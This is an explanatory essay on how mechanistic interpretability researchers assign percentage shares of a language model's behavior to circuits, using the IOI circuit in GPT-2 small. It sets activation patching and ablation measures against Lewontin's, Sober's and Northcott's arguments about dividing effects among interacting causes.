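# Apportioning causal responsibility among interacting neural network mechanisms

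## What it means to say a circuit explains part of a behavior

Apportioning causal responsibility in a neural network means stating how much of the network's behavior is due to each of its parts. The problem arises in mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines the computation inside a trained network to work out how it produces its outputs. Researchers in this field often report their results as percentages. For example, they might say that a circuit, a small group of parts inside a language model, explains 70 percent of the model's ability to complete a certain kind of sentence. This percentage is easy to interpret if each part adds a fixed amount to the result regardless of the others. It is much harder to interpret when one part's effect depends on the state of the others. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974, writing about genes and environments, that such percentages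 are meaningless when the causes interact in this way.

### Components and the residual stream

The language models in question are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and modify these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each token position as a running sum, called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's own vector, and each layer reads from it and adds its output back. After the last layer, a matrix multiplication converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

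Attention heads and MLP layers both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far, takes a weighted average of what it reads at those tokens, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. The head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately and passes the vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate outputs, so a researcher can intervene on one head without changing the others in that layer.

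A component is any part of the network that allows this kind of separate intervention. It can be a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or an expert (one of several sub-networks that some models route tokens between). The researcher chooses which kind to use. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists this choice as a separate step in the usual workflow, after choosing a behavior and a way to score it, and before running the experiments that discard whatever the behavior does not need.

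Components' outputs add up in the residual stream, but their effects may not. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, and their attention weights and neurons respond to it nonlinearly. A component can therefore affect the final score in two ways. Its direct contribution is what its own output vector adds to the score. Its indirect effect comes from changing what later components read, and so what they compute.

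### Indirect object identification

A circuit is a set of components said to carry out a given behavior. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, predicts the last word of a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its correct ending is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads, with the connections between them, that carries out something close to this procedure.

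At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal into the residual stream that this name has occurred before, and where. Previous-token heads supply a parallel route by copying information about the first "John" onto the next token, "went", where induction heads read it and produce much the same signal. At the last token, "to", name mover heads attend to names and copy whichever name they attend to into the output. S-inhibition heads (S for subject), also active at "to", attend to the second "John" and pass the signal to the name movers, which makes them attend less to both occurrences of "John". The name movers then put on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, here "Mary", and copy it.

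Two of the remaining heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name they attend to, and so of the right answer. The others are backup heads, which take over the copying when a researcher disables the regular name movers. The circuit is old by the standards of the field and the model is tiny, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate components.

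### Scoring and intervening

The usual score for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of d makes the right name e^d times as probable as the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability for a reason that also matters when assigning shares of responsibility. Each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and so adds a definite amount to the logit difference, up to a normalization step just before the logits. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise the corresponding probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. The logit difference also ignores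 components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only register that a name should come next. However, if a model confidently gives the wrong name, indiscriminate damage that leaves it undecided between the two names will raise the logit difference, and may look like a partial repair.

Researchers can test how a component affects the score by ablating it, which means replacing its output with a value meant to remove its information, called the baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) surveys the options for this value, including a vector of zeros, the component's average output over a set of prompts, and its output on one other prompt. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues therefore used averages over sentences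 with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. This average removes the information about which name a head was passing along but keeps the information that it was passing along a name.

Activation patching works with two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three runs of the model. The clean run takes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the output of every component of interest. The corrupted run takes a similar prompt with a different answer, "The Colosseum is in". The patched run takes the corrupted prompt again, except that one component's output comes from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The usual measure of the movement is

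(patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it brings back the clean behavior in full. With a clean score of 4, a corrupted score of −2 and a patched score of 1, the component restores half of the behavior.

Patching also works in the opposite direction, by copying corrupted outputs into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behavior back, and corrupting it tests whether it is necessary for the behavior.

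A little notation makes the difference exact. For any set S of components, let v(S) be the behavior score when the components in S work normally and the researcher has ablated all the others. Then v(all) is the score of the intact model, 3.56 for IOI, and v(none) is whatever score remains with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues evaluate their circuit with the same function under another name. For a single component A,

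- the gain on restoration is v(A) − v(none), the rise in the score when A works and everything else stays ablated;
- the loss on removal is v(all) − v(all except A), the fall in the score when only A is ablated.

Patching experiments estimate closely related quantities, but a patch inserts the output that A produced in the clean run, when everything before A was working. In v(A), A has to compute its output from a stream that the ablations have already emptied of information. A name mover with its clean output patched in will still write "Mary", even in a run where no S-inhibition head passes on useful information. Under v(A), the same name mover working alone would receive no information about which name to copy.

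### Four readings of 70 percent

"This circuit explains 70 percent of the behavior" can now mean at least four things. Here C is the circuit, and we assume for simplicity that v(none) is 0.

The claim may be about what the circuit achieves alone. For example, a researcher ablates everything outside C and finds that v(C) is 70 percent of v(all). Interpretability researchers use the term faithfulness for how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior under this kind of ablation. The best-known example is the 87 percent that Wang and colleagues report for the IOI circuit.

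The claim may instead be about what the model loses without the circuit. For example, a researcher ablates C, leaves the rest of the model intact, and finds that the score falls by 70 percent. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares models by the percentage drop in logit difference after ablating the single most important head, and by the number of heads that must be ablated to cause an 80 percent drop. One head was enough in all three Qwen2.5 models, while Pythia models needed two to five. In the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, ablating that one head made the logit difference negative, meaning the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. This is a loss of more than 100 percent, which is hard to interpret as a share of the behavior.

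Researchers can also compute the percentage without ablation, from each component's direct contribution to the output. The final residual stream is a sum, so the logit difference splits exactly into direct contributions, and the share of C is the sum of its contributions divided by the total. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for models that learn from a dozen labelled examples in the prompt which of two invented labels to give a new sentence. Their score, a difference of log-probabilities called the margin, averaged 0.68 in Qwen3-4B. The attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 (97 percent), the heads in the nine layers before them 0.14 (21 percent), and the late MLP layers −0.11 (−16 percent).

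These shares sum to the total by construction, but they leave out everything a component does through later ones. The nine layers that contribute only 0.14 contain the "reader" heads that look up the matching labels, and knocking out twenty readers on a new set of prompts lowered the margin by 0.74. Gao and Gao conclude that the readers are the source of the answer but write little of it themselves. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of language models' sign errors in mathematics, reports a starker case. Late heads of a Gemma model had a direct contribution of zero, but ablating them still changed the output because they acted through the MLP layers after them.

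Finally, 70 percent may be the share of the score's variance across prompts that the circuit accounts for. This can be far from the circuit's share of the average score. Suppose a circuit adds 7 to the logit difference on every prompt, while the rest of the model adds 1 on half of the prompts and 5 on the other half. The score averages 10 and the circuit supplies 70 percent of that average, but it accounts for none of the variance because its contribution is the same on every prompt.

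Some published shares look like shares of variance but measure something else. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's yes or no to one question shifts its answer to the next. The "share" carried by ten attention heads is the slope of a line, fitted across many pairs of questions, that relates the shift reproduced by patching those heads to the full shift. It was 28 to 40 percent in the two largest models and 106 to 144 percent in seven others, most of them small. Unlike an ordinary share of variance, a slope can exceed 100 percent. When Armstrong knocked out the same ten heads in those seven models, the shift reversed, to between −15 and −36 percent of its original size.

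### Two components, three systems

The distinction between restoring and removing components matters even in a system with only two, A and B. Suppose the system scores v(none) = 0 with neither component and v(AB) = 10 with both, so each point is 10 percent of the intact system's score. If A is a circuit and B is the rest of the model, A's gain on restoration is the circuit's score when it works alone. Three such systems differ only in what A and B score separately.

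| System | v(A) | v(B) | Gain on restoration, A | Loss on removal, A | Gain on restoration, B | Loss on removal, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6.5 | 3.5 | 65% | 65% | 35% | 35% |
| Synergistic | 4 | 1 | 40% | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| Redundant | 9 | 6 | 90% | 40% | 60% | 10% |

In the additive system, A adds 6.5 points whether or not B is working, so testing A alone and removing it both give 65 percent. In the synergistic system, A alone scores only 4 points, but removing it lowers the score by 9, from 10 to the 1 point that B scores alone. In the redundant system, A alone scores 9 points, but removing it lowers the score by only 4, because B alone still scores 6.

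The quantity behind the disagreement is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

It is 0 in the additive system, 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 in the synergistic one and 10 − 9 − 6 = −5 in the redundant one. A positive interaction is synergy, where components achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone. A negative one is redundancy, where components can stand in for one another. A's loss on removal is v(AB) − v(B), and its gain on restoration is v(A) − v(none). If one subtracts the second expression from the first, what remains is exactly the interaction, so

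loss on removal = gain on restoration + interaction.

The same equation holds for B with the same interaction term, so removal credits the full 5 points of synergy once to A and again to B. The losses in the synergistic system therefore add up to 150 percent, while the gains, which credit the synergy to neither component, add up to 50 percent. In a redundant system, the losses add up to less than 100 percent and the gains to more. Rescaling each pair of figures to sum to 100 does not make the two methods agree, because A's share of the synergistic system is then 80 percent by restoration and 60 percent by removal.

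AND and OR gates are the extreme cases. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if a behavior requires both A and B, restoring only one has no effect and removing either eliminates the behavior, whereas if either is enough, restoring one recovers the whole behavior and removing one has no effect. Transformers contain softer versions of both. Heads that work in series, such as the duplicate-token and S-inhibition heads, resemble AND gates, and heads that can do the same job in parallel resemble OR gates.

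The discrepancies in real models are at least as large as those in the table. Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every attention head of GPT-2 small in both directions on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Restoring one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. Its interaction with the rest of the model is therefore −2.281. The head ranked first among the 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by removal. The two procedures can rank components differently only when there are more than two, because with two components A leads B by v(A) − v(B) under either procedure.

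A's effect on the score is 40 percent without B and 90 percent with it. Both figures in the table are exact, so larger samples would not bring them closer together. The question is whether A has a share of the 10 points at all and, if so, what rule should determine it.

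## Lewontin's argument against dividing an effect among interacting causes

Lewontin argued that when causes interact, their effect can't be divided into a share for each cause. He made the argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), an essay about heritability, which is the proportion of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between its members. In 1969, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores among white Americans that genes largely explained the difference in average scores between white and black Americans. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) recounts that Lewontin had already attacked this inference in 1970. In the 1974 essay, he turned to the statistical method behind it.

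Lewontin's immediate target was the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change. Even if a trait has a heritability of 1 in some population, meaning that all of its variation is associated with genetic differences, a simple change in the environment may still alter it completely. Otherwise, he remarks, inborn errors of metabolism would be incurable.

He thought this mistake came from confusing two questions about causes. One is which of two alternative causes is responsible. A doctor may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from the environment acting on many ordinary genes, and evidence may decide between them. The other is how much each cause supplied. Every person's height comes from both genes and the environment, so asking how much each supplied means asking how to divide a joint product.

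Lewontin illustrates the difficulty with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't determine how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. He considers it even more absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height is due to fertilizer and what proportion to water. A similar problem arises for the S-inhibition heads and the name movers in the IOI circuit, since neither group produces the right answer without the other.

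### From the trait to its variance

Statisticians have a standard way around this problem, the analysis of variance. Instead of dividing one person's height, they divide the differences between people. Lewontin writes the model as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e.

Here Y is an individual's score on the trait and μ is the population average. G is the average score of everyone with the same genotype (genetic makeup), and E is the average score of everyone in the same environment. GE, the interaction, is what remains of the average score for that combination of genotype and environment after subtracting μ and the deviations of G and E from μ. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as measurement error. If genotypes are spread evenly across environments, the variance of Y is the sum of the variances of the four terms, and the genetic share is the variance of G divided by the variance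 of Y.

Lewontin's first objection is that the equation is a tautology. GE and e are defined as what the other terms leave over, so the two sides are equal for any data. Every term is also in units of the trait, so the environmental term for height is in centimeters, not degrees of temperature or grams of fertilizer. If that term is small, the environments may have hardly differed, or they may have differed greatly while these genotypes were insensitive to them. Anyone planning to change the environment needs to know which is true, but can't tell from the equation.

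His other complaint is that the averages depend on the population. G is an average over the environments that happen to occur in it, and E is an average over the genotypes that do. If the frequencies change, the averages change, and so do the shares. Lewontin calls the result a local analysis, one that holds for a particular population at a particular time. A small invented example shows how much the frequencies can matter.

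| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Genotype 2 | 20 | 10 |

If the two genotypes are equally common, half of all individuals score 10 and half score 20, so the mean is 15 and the variance is 25, however common each environment is. If the environments are equally common too, both genotypes average 15, so the genetic share of the variance is 0 percent. The environmental share is also 0, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

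If environment 1 instead has a frequency of 0.9, genotype 1 averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and genotype 2 averages 19. Each is 4 points from the mean, so the genetic variance is 4² = 16, which is 64 percent of the total variance of 25. The table is unchanged, so genes and environments still produce the trait in the same way. If environment 2 has the frequency of 0.9, the genetic share is again 64 percent, but genotype 1 has the higher average. If the environments are equally common and genotype 1 has a frequency of 0.9, the environmental share is 64 percent and the genetic share returns to 0.

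Lewontin concludes that the separation of causes is an illusion, because genetic variance depends on which environments are common and environmental variance depends on which genotypes are common.

### The norm of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the table itself. A norm of reaction is the correspondence between a trait and every combination of genotype and environment, and geneticists usually draw it as a graph with one curve per genotype. It does not change when the frequencies of the genotypes and environments do. Lewontin's real example was an experiment that recorded how many fruit fly larvae of each genetic line survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few lines did badly at every temperature. Most of the other lines had curves that crossed, so the better of two lines at one temperature was often the worse at another. Shen and Feldman describe a later experiment in which Lewontin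 and his student Anand Gupta counted bristles on flies raised at different temperatures and again found that the effect of temperature differed between strains.

The norm of reaction also allows predictions that people often wrongly draw from variance shares. Jensen had described the genetic variance as the variation that would remain if everyone had the same environment. In a second invented table, all four combinations are equally common.

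| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Genotype 2 | 10 | 30 |

The mean is 15. Three of the four cells are 5 points below it and one is 15 points above, so the total variance is (25 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 75. Genotype, environment and interaction account for 25 each. On Jensen's reading, putting everyone in the same environment should leave a variance of 25. But the variance falls to 0 if everyone moves to environment 1, where all scores are 10, and rises to 100 if everyone moves to environment 2, where half score 10 and half score 30. Removing environmental differences can therefore increase the variance, because the genotypes differ only in environment 2. Fixing the genotype also gives a variance of 0 or 100, depending on which genotype is fixed.

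### The additive exception

Lewontin allows one exception, which is when genotype and environment are additive. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so their norms of reaction are parallel lines, and an analysis of variance in one population recovers differences that hold in all the others. Strictly, though, the percentages of variance can still change between populations. Suppose genotype 1 scores 10 and 14 in the two environments and genotype 2 scores 16 and 20, always 6 points more. If both genotypes and both environments are equally common, the genetic share of the variance is 69 percent. If only the frequency of environment 1 changes, to 0.9, the genetic share rises to 86 percent because the environments now vary less.

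Many researchers assume additivity without having measured any norms of reaction, and Lewontin replies to four reasons for doing so. Some appeal to simplicity and expect the separate effects of causes to matter more than their interactions. Lewontin calls this a prejudice. He argues that in many systems the separate effects are large at first and fade as the system approaches equilibrium, until mostly interactions are left. Additive genetic variance fades this way under natural selection. Others defend the additive model as a first approximation, like a straight line fitted to a curve near one point. Such a line is accurate only near that point, so anyone who defends the model this way concedes that the analysis is local.

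The most scientific-looking reason is that researchers have tested for interaction and found little. Lewontin objects that a test within one population, over a narrow range of environments, will usually underestimate the interaction over the full range. In the first table above, for example, if environment 1 has a frequency of 0.99, genotype accounts for 96 percent of the variance and interaction for 4 percent, although the two genotypes reverse their order completely between environments. The remaining reason, in his view, is convenience. Jensen had published a diagram in which the IQ scores of different genotypes kept the same order in every environment and spread further apart as environments improved, but Lewontin saw no evidence for it.

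Wahlsten (1990), in *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction*, adds a statistical reason to distrust a test that finds no interaction. The analysis of variance has much less power to detect interactions than to detect separate effects, so it often misses real ones. In a two-by-two experiment, the effect of genotype is the difference between two averages, each taken over two cells. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting all four cell means without averaging, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction of 5 points therefore takes four times as many subjects as detecting a genotype effect of 5 points. Researchers who adopt an additive model after finding no significant interaction may have missed one because their experiment was too small.

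Wahlsten also warns against transforming the data until the interaction disappears. If the four cells score 1, 2, 4 and 8, the interaction is 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, but the logarithms of the same scores are additive. Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale, and a new scale amounts to a different causal model. Interpretability researchers face the same choice of scale when they score a behavior in logits or probabilities.

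### The case for heritability

Lewontin ended by suggesting that geneticists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities." Many who accept his reasoning think this goes too far. The sociologist Jeremy Freese (2006) agrees with the main points but replies, in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, that an estimate about a population is perfectly meaningful if readers take it only as that. Breeders rely on one such estimate, narrow-sense heritability (the share of variance that comes from genetic effects that add up), to predict how far selection will move the next generation. If this share is 0.5 and the chosen parents average 4 cm above the herd, their offspring should average about 2 cm above it. Lewontin accepted this kind of prediction as a legitimate purpose, though he considered the question academic for humans.

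The philosopher Neven Sesardic replied to Lewontin that a cause that operates only in certain conditions is still a cause, so a local analysis may be a causal analysis and not only a means of prediction. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, finds this convincing. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press caused the movement even though it would have done nothing on a computer with different wiring. Oftedal is less persuaded by his claim that heritability carries over to similar environments, because small differences between environments may have large effects and nobody knows which environments count as similar for a trait like IQ. Sesardic also claims that additivity is common in human behavior, but this seems to her to rest on the absence of evidence against it.

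Bourrat (2022), in *Unifying heritability in evolutionary theory*, offers a related defense of heritability. On the account of causation he adopts, X causes Y if an intervention that changes only X would change Y, and a relationship that holds in few backgrounds is less stable but no less causal. He adds that the problem isn't specific to heritability, because no single number can describe a relationship between interacting causes. This extends Lewontin's difficulty to every field with interacting causes, including the study of neural networks. Bourrat also quotes R. A. Fisher, the founder of the analysis of variance, who advised in 1918 against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology still hold that heritability is misleading about the genetic causes of human traits, though Sesardic,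 Bourrat and a few others disagree.

The defenders' best evidence comes from *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008), which reviewed estimates from animals, plants and people. It concluded that additive effects typically account for over half of the genetic variance and often for nearly all of it. Part of the evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if genetic effects are additive and shared upbringing contributes nothing, identical twins should correlate twice as strongly. Over 86 traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins. A shared environment could mask non-additive effects in this comparison, but only if it cancelled them almost exactly.

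Hill and colleagues' data concern interactions between genes, whereas Lewontin wrote mainly about genes and environments, but the same logic applies to any pair of causes. Their explanation of the result does not require genes to act additively. They analyzed a model with the same crossing pattern as the first table above, but with a second gene in place of the environment. None of the genetic variance is additive when both variants of each gene are equally common, but 88 percent of it is additive when one variant of each gene has a frequency of 0.1. Most genetic variants in nature are rare, so most individuals carry the same variant of any given gene. The effect of a second gene then looks constant because the first gene hardly varies. Hill and colleagues infer that interactions between genes are unlikely to produce much interaction variance. This helps breeders, but it also means that a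 small interaction variance is weak evidence that the genes do not interact.

*The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (Huang and Mackay, 2016) shows that the additive share is large partly because geneticists fit the additive pattern first. Suppose a gene has two equally common variants, A and a, so that a quarter of individuals are aa, half are Aa and a quarter are AA. If A is fully dominant, one copy has the same effect as two, and the three groups might score −1, 1 and 1. The conventional analysis fits a straight line to the number of A copies, attributes the variance along that line to additive effects, and attributes only the remainder to dominance. It therefore classifies 67 percent of the variance as additive, even though the gene is fully dominant.

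One can just as easily fit the dominant pattern first, aa against the other two groups, and count only the remainder as additive. For a purely additive gene with scores of −1, 0 and 1, the "dominance" share is then also 67 percent. The variance that either pattern could account for is attributed to whichever one the analyst fits first.

Huang and Mackay tried the same thing on the heights of 5,497 unrelated people. In one analysis, they assumed that the rarer variant of every gene was recessive. In another, they paired genetic markers at random and treated each pair as interacting. Both assumptions were arbitrary, and both explained somewhat more of the variation in height than the additive pattern did. Huang and Mackay recommend neither method and keep the conventional one for predicting the results of selection. They conclude that the share of variation explained by any such pattern does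 not reveal how the genes act.

Studies of yeast, where experimenters control both genes and growing conditions, have produced evidence for both sides. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (2015) reports that additive effects accounted for 43 percent of the variation on average and interactions between pairs of genes for 9 percent. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026) reports that genetic differences accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation in each of ten growing conditions. The purely additive share ranged from 38 percent in a rich medium to 76 percent with cadmium chloride, so how additive the genes appeared depended on the environment.

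### Component states in place of genotypes

The argument applies to neural networks as well as to biology, because it requires only two or more causes, a numerical outcome, and a population to average over, all of which a network provides.

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Genotype | The state of one component: working, ablated or patched |
| Environment | The prompt, and the states of all other components |
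| Trait | The behavior score |
| Population | The prompt set and the baseline, with how often the other components are ablated |
| Norm of reaction | The score for every combination of component states on every prompt |

The loss on removal and the gain on restoration then measure the same component in two environments. The rest of the network always works in the first and never works in the second. In the redundant two-component system described earlier, A adds 4 points in the first environment and 9 in the second. Ablating B half of the time would give A an average effect of 6.5, and other frequencies would give averages between 4 and 9.

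The mix of prompts has the same influence. Suppose the rows of the first table in this section are a head when ablated and when working, and the columns are two kinds of prompt. The head raises the score by 10 on the first kind and lowers it by 10 on the second. Its average effect is 0 on an even mixture and 8 on a mixture with 90 percent of the first kind. The baseline also depends on the choice of prompts if it is an output averaged over a set of them. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over a different set of sentences, they would have changed what counts as removing a head.

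Shen and Feldman ask which distribution of genotypes and environments should be the standard: a uniform distribution, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history has produced. Defenders of heritability can point to an actual herd or country, but a prompt set such as the IOI sentences comes from templates that researchers wrote and represents no population beyond itself. The argument that a variance share is a meaningful population parameter is therefore weaker for most circuits than for milk yield, unless the prompts fairly sample some use of the model that people care about.

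Lewontin also objected that the analysis of variance is too general, because different causal arrangements can produce the same result. In the earlier example, A and B alone score 4 and 1 in the synergistic system, and 9 and 6 in the redundant one. If a researcher runs each system equally often with neither component working, with only A, with only B and with both, then in both systems A accounts for 70 percent of the variance, B for 20 percent and the interaction for 10 percent. Variance is an average of squares, so it doesn't show whether the interaction is positive or negative, and therefore can't distinguish components that need each other from components that can replace each other. Yet removing A from the intact system lowers the score by 9 points in the synergistic case and 4 in the redundant one.

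The analogy between genetics and neural networks fails in one important respect, because researchers have nearly complete control over a network. Lewontin admitted that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes him for reasoning from plants and flies, whose genes and surroundings an experimenter controls, to people, where no such control exists. A researcher studying a network can run the same weights on the same prompt as often as necessary, with any set of components ablated, and record the score each time. Human geneticists analyze variance partly because they cannot run such experiments, a reason that does not apply to interpretability researchers.

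The number of combinations makes it hard to measure every interaction. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so each prompt has 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, combinations of working and ablated heads. Even the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million. But measuring only the interaction between each pair of heads, with all the others intact, takes 10,441 runs per prompt: one of the full model, 144 with a single head ablated, and 10,296 with two. This is a modest computation for a model of that size, and researchers have begun to measure such interactions directly.

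Bourrat notes that it makes no sense to ask what an organism would be like with no genotype, so geneticists can only compare one genotype with another. Ablating a network component is also a comparison, although it may seem to provide a true absence and so a zero from which to count the component's contribution. The ablated component still outputs a baseline, and its measured effect is the difference between two outputs. Every entry in a network's norm of reaction is a score under some combination of conditions, and comparing entries shows only how much difference a change makes. The philosopher Elliott Sober later argued that how much a cause contributes is a separate question, which can be answered in some cases, such as when a gravitational and an electrical force act on the same particle.

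## When causes contribute in a common currency, and whether transformer components do

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 1994, first published in 1988) distinguishes how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. Its first example is a case where the two are the same. A charged particle accelerates under gravity and an electrical force. Newton's law of gravity gives the first force, Coulomb's law gives the second, and F = ma converts each into an acceleration. If gravity accounts for 6 m/s² and electricity for 4 m/s² in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 10 m/s², and gravity contributed 60 percent. Gravity also made a difference of 6 m/s², because the particle would accelerate at only 4 m/s² without it, unless a backup force replaced gravity.

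We can compare the two contributions because both are measured in a common currency, force. The answer is also local, meaning it depends only on the forces acting on this particle. We don't need to know about other particles or what would have happened in other circumstances.

Sober then asks whether the height of one person, Jane, is due more to her genes or to her environment. No law converts Jane's genes into some number of centimeters and her diet into another number. For contrast, Sober imagines a biology in which genes and environment both supply "height particles", and a person's height depends only on how many particles she has. In that world, we could measure how much of Jane's height came from her genes by counting the particles from each source.

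Causes in physics don't always have a common currency either. For example, the distance a cannonball travels depends on its launch speed and the barrel's angle. On level ground, without air resistance, the distance is v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the speed, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. A ball fired at 100 m/s and 15 degrees lands about 510 meters away. None of those meters came from the speed alone or the angle alone, because a ball with no speed goes nowhere at any angle and a ball fired straight up lands where it started.

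### Additivity and local answers

Lewontin made an exception for additive causes, but Sober holds that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a local answer. A table of invented corn heights, in centimeters, from *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) helps show why it is not sufficient.

| Plant strain | SuperGro fertilizer | FastGro fertilizer | Green fertilizer |
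|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The table is perfectly additive. SuperGro produces 60 cm more growth than Green whatever the strain, and the Expensive strain grows 10 cm taller than the Cheap one whatever the fertilizer. We can therefore divide the 70 cm difference between the plants in the top left and bottom right corners into 60 cm due to fertilizer and 10 cm due to strain. But we can't divide the total height of either plant this way, because even the shorter plant's 75 cm required both genes and an environment.

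The height particles show why additivity is not necessary. Suppose Jane's genes release 120 particles and her diet directly supplies another 50. On a poorer diet, her genes would have released only 100 and the diet would have supplied 30. The causes interact, because the number of particles her genes release depends on her diet. But if each particle adds 1 cm, Jane is 170 cm tall, and we can still count 120 cm from her genes and 50 cm from her diet.

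A second question is how much difference Jane's diet made, which depends on the diet we compare it with. On the poorer diet she would have been 130 cm tall, so her actual diet made a difference of 40 cm, half of it through her genes. We can't learn which diet to compare hers with by counting her particles, so this question has no local answer. Northcott quotes Sober's own conclusion that "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be."

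### Northcott's measure of causal strength

Northcott thinks scientists should accept this dependence on alternatives and state it openly. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W).

Here C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is the alternative we compare it with, and W is the background, which should be the same in both terms as far as possible, as in a controlled experiment. For the 145 cm corn plant, SuperGro has a strength of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilizers, and the Expensive strain has a strength of 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. If we instead compare the plant's genes with no genes, and its environment with one in which nothing grows, the genes and the environment each have a strength of 145 cm. Northcott sees no paradox in this, because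 genes and environment together also have a strength of 145 cm, and he does not require the strengths of separate causes to add up to the effect.

He proposes this measure as a replacement for the analysis of variance. In the corn example, the sum of squares is 5,400 for fertilizer and 150 for strain, so the analysis of variance always ranks fertilizer as the stronger cause. But which one matters more to a farmer depends on the changes she can make. Suppose she now uses every strain and every fertilizer equally. If she can either raise SuperGro's share of the field to 40 percent or plant only the Expensive strain, the fertilizer change adds 3 cm to the average height and the strain change adds 5 cm. If she can instead raise either SuperGro's share to 50 percent or the Expensive strain's share to two-thirds, the fertilizer change adds 7.5 cm and the strain change adds only 2.5 cm.

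When causes interact, the analysis of variance can be a poor guide to decisions even about the cases in its own table. In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse would raise the yield to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. Averaged over the two greenhouses, both strains yield 5, so the analysis of variance shows no separate effect of strain. It does show one for the greenhouse, since the old greenhouse averages 6 and the new one 4. Yet a farmer who can afford only one improvement should buy the new strain. The yield with both improvements is irrelevant to her decision, but the analysis of variance includes it in the averages for the new strain and the new greenhouse.

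Loss on removal and gain on restoration are both instances of Northcott's measure. They share C1 (the component working) and C0 (the component ablated) and differ only in W, the state of the other components. Northcott would advise a researcher to report the alternative and the background along with the number, which makes the number meaningful but doesn't turn it into a share.

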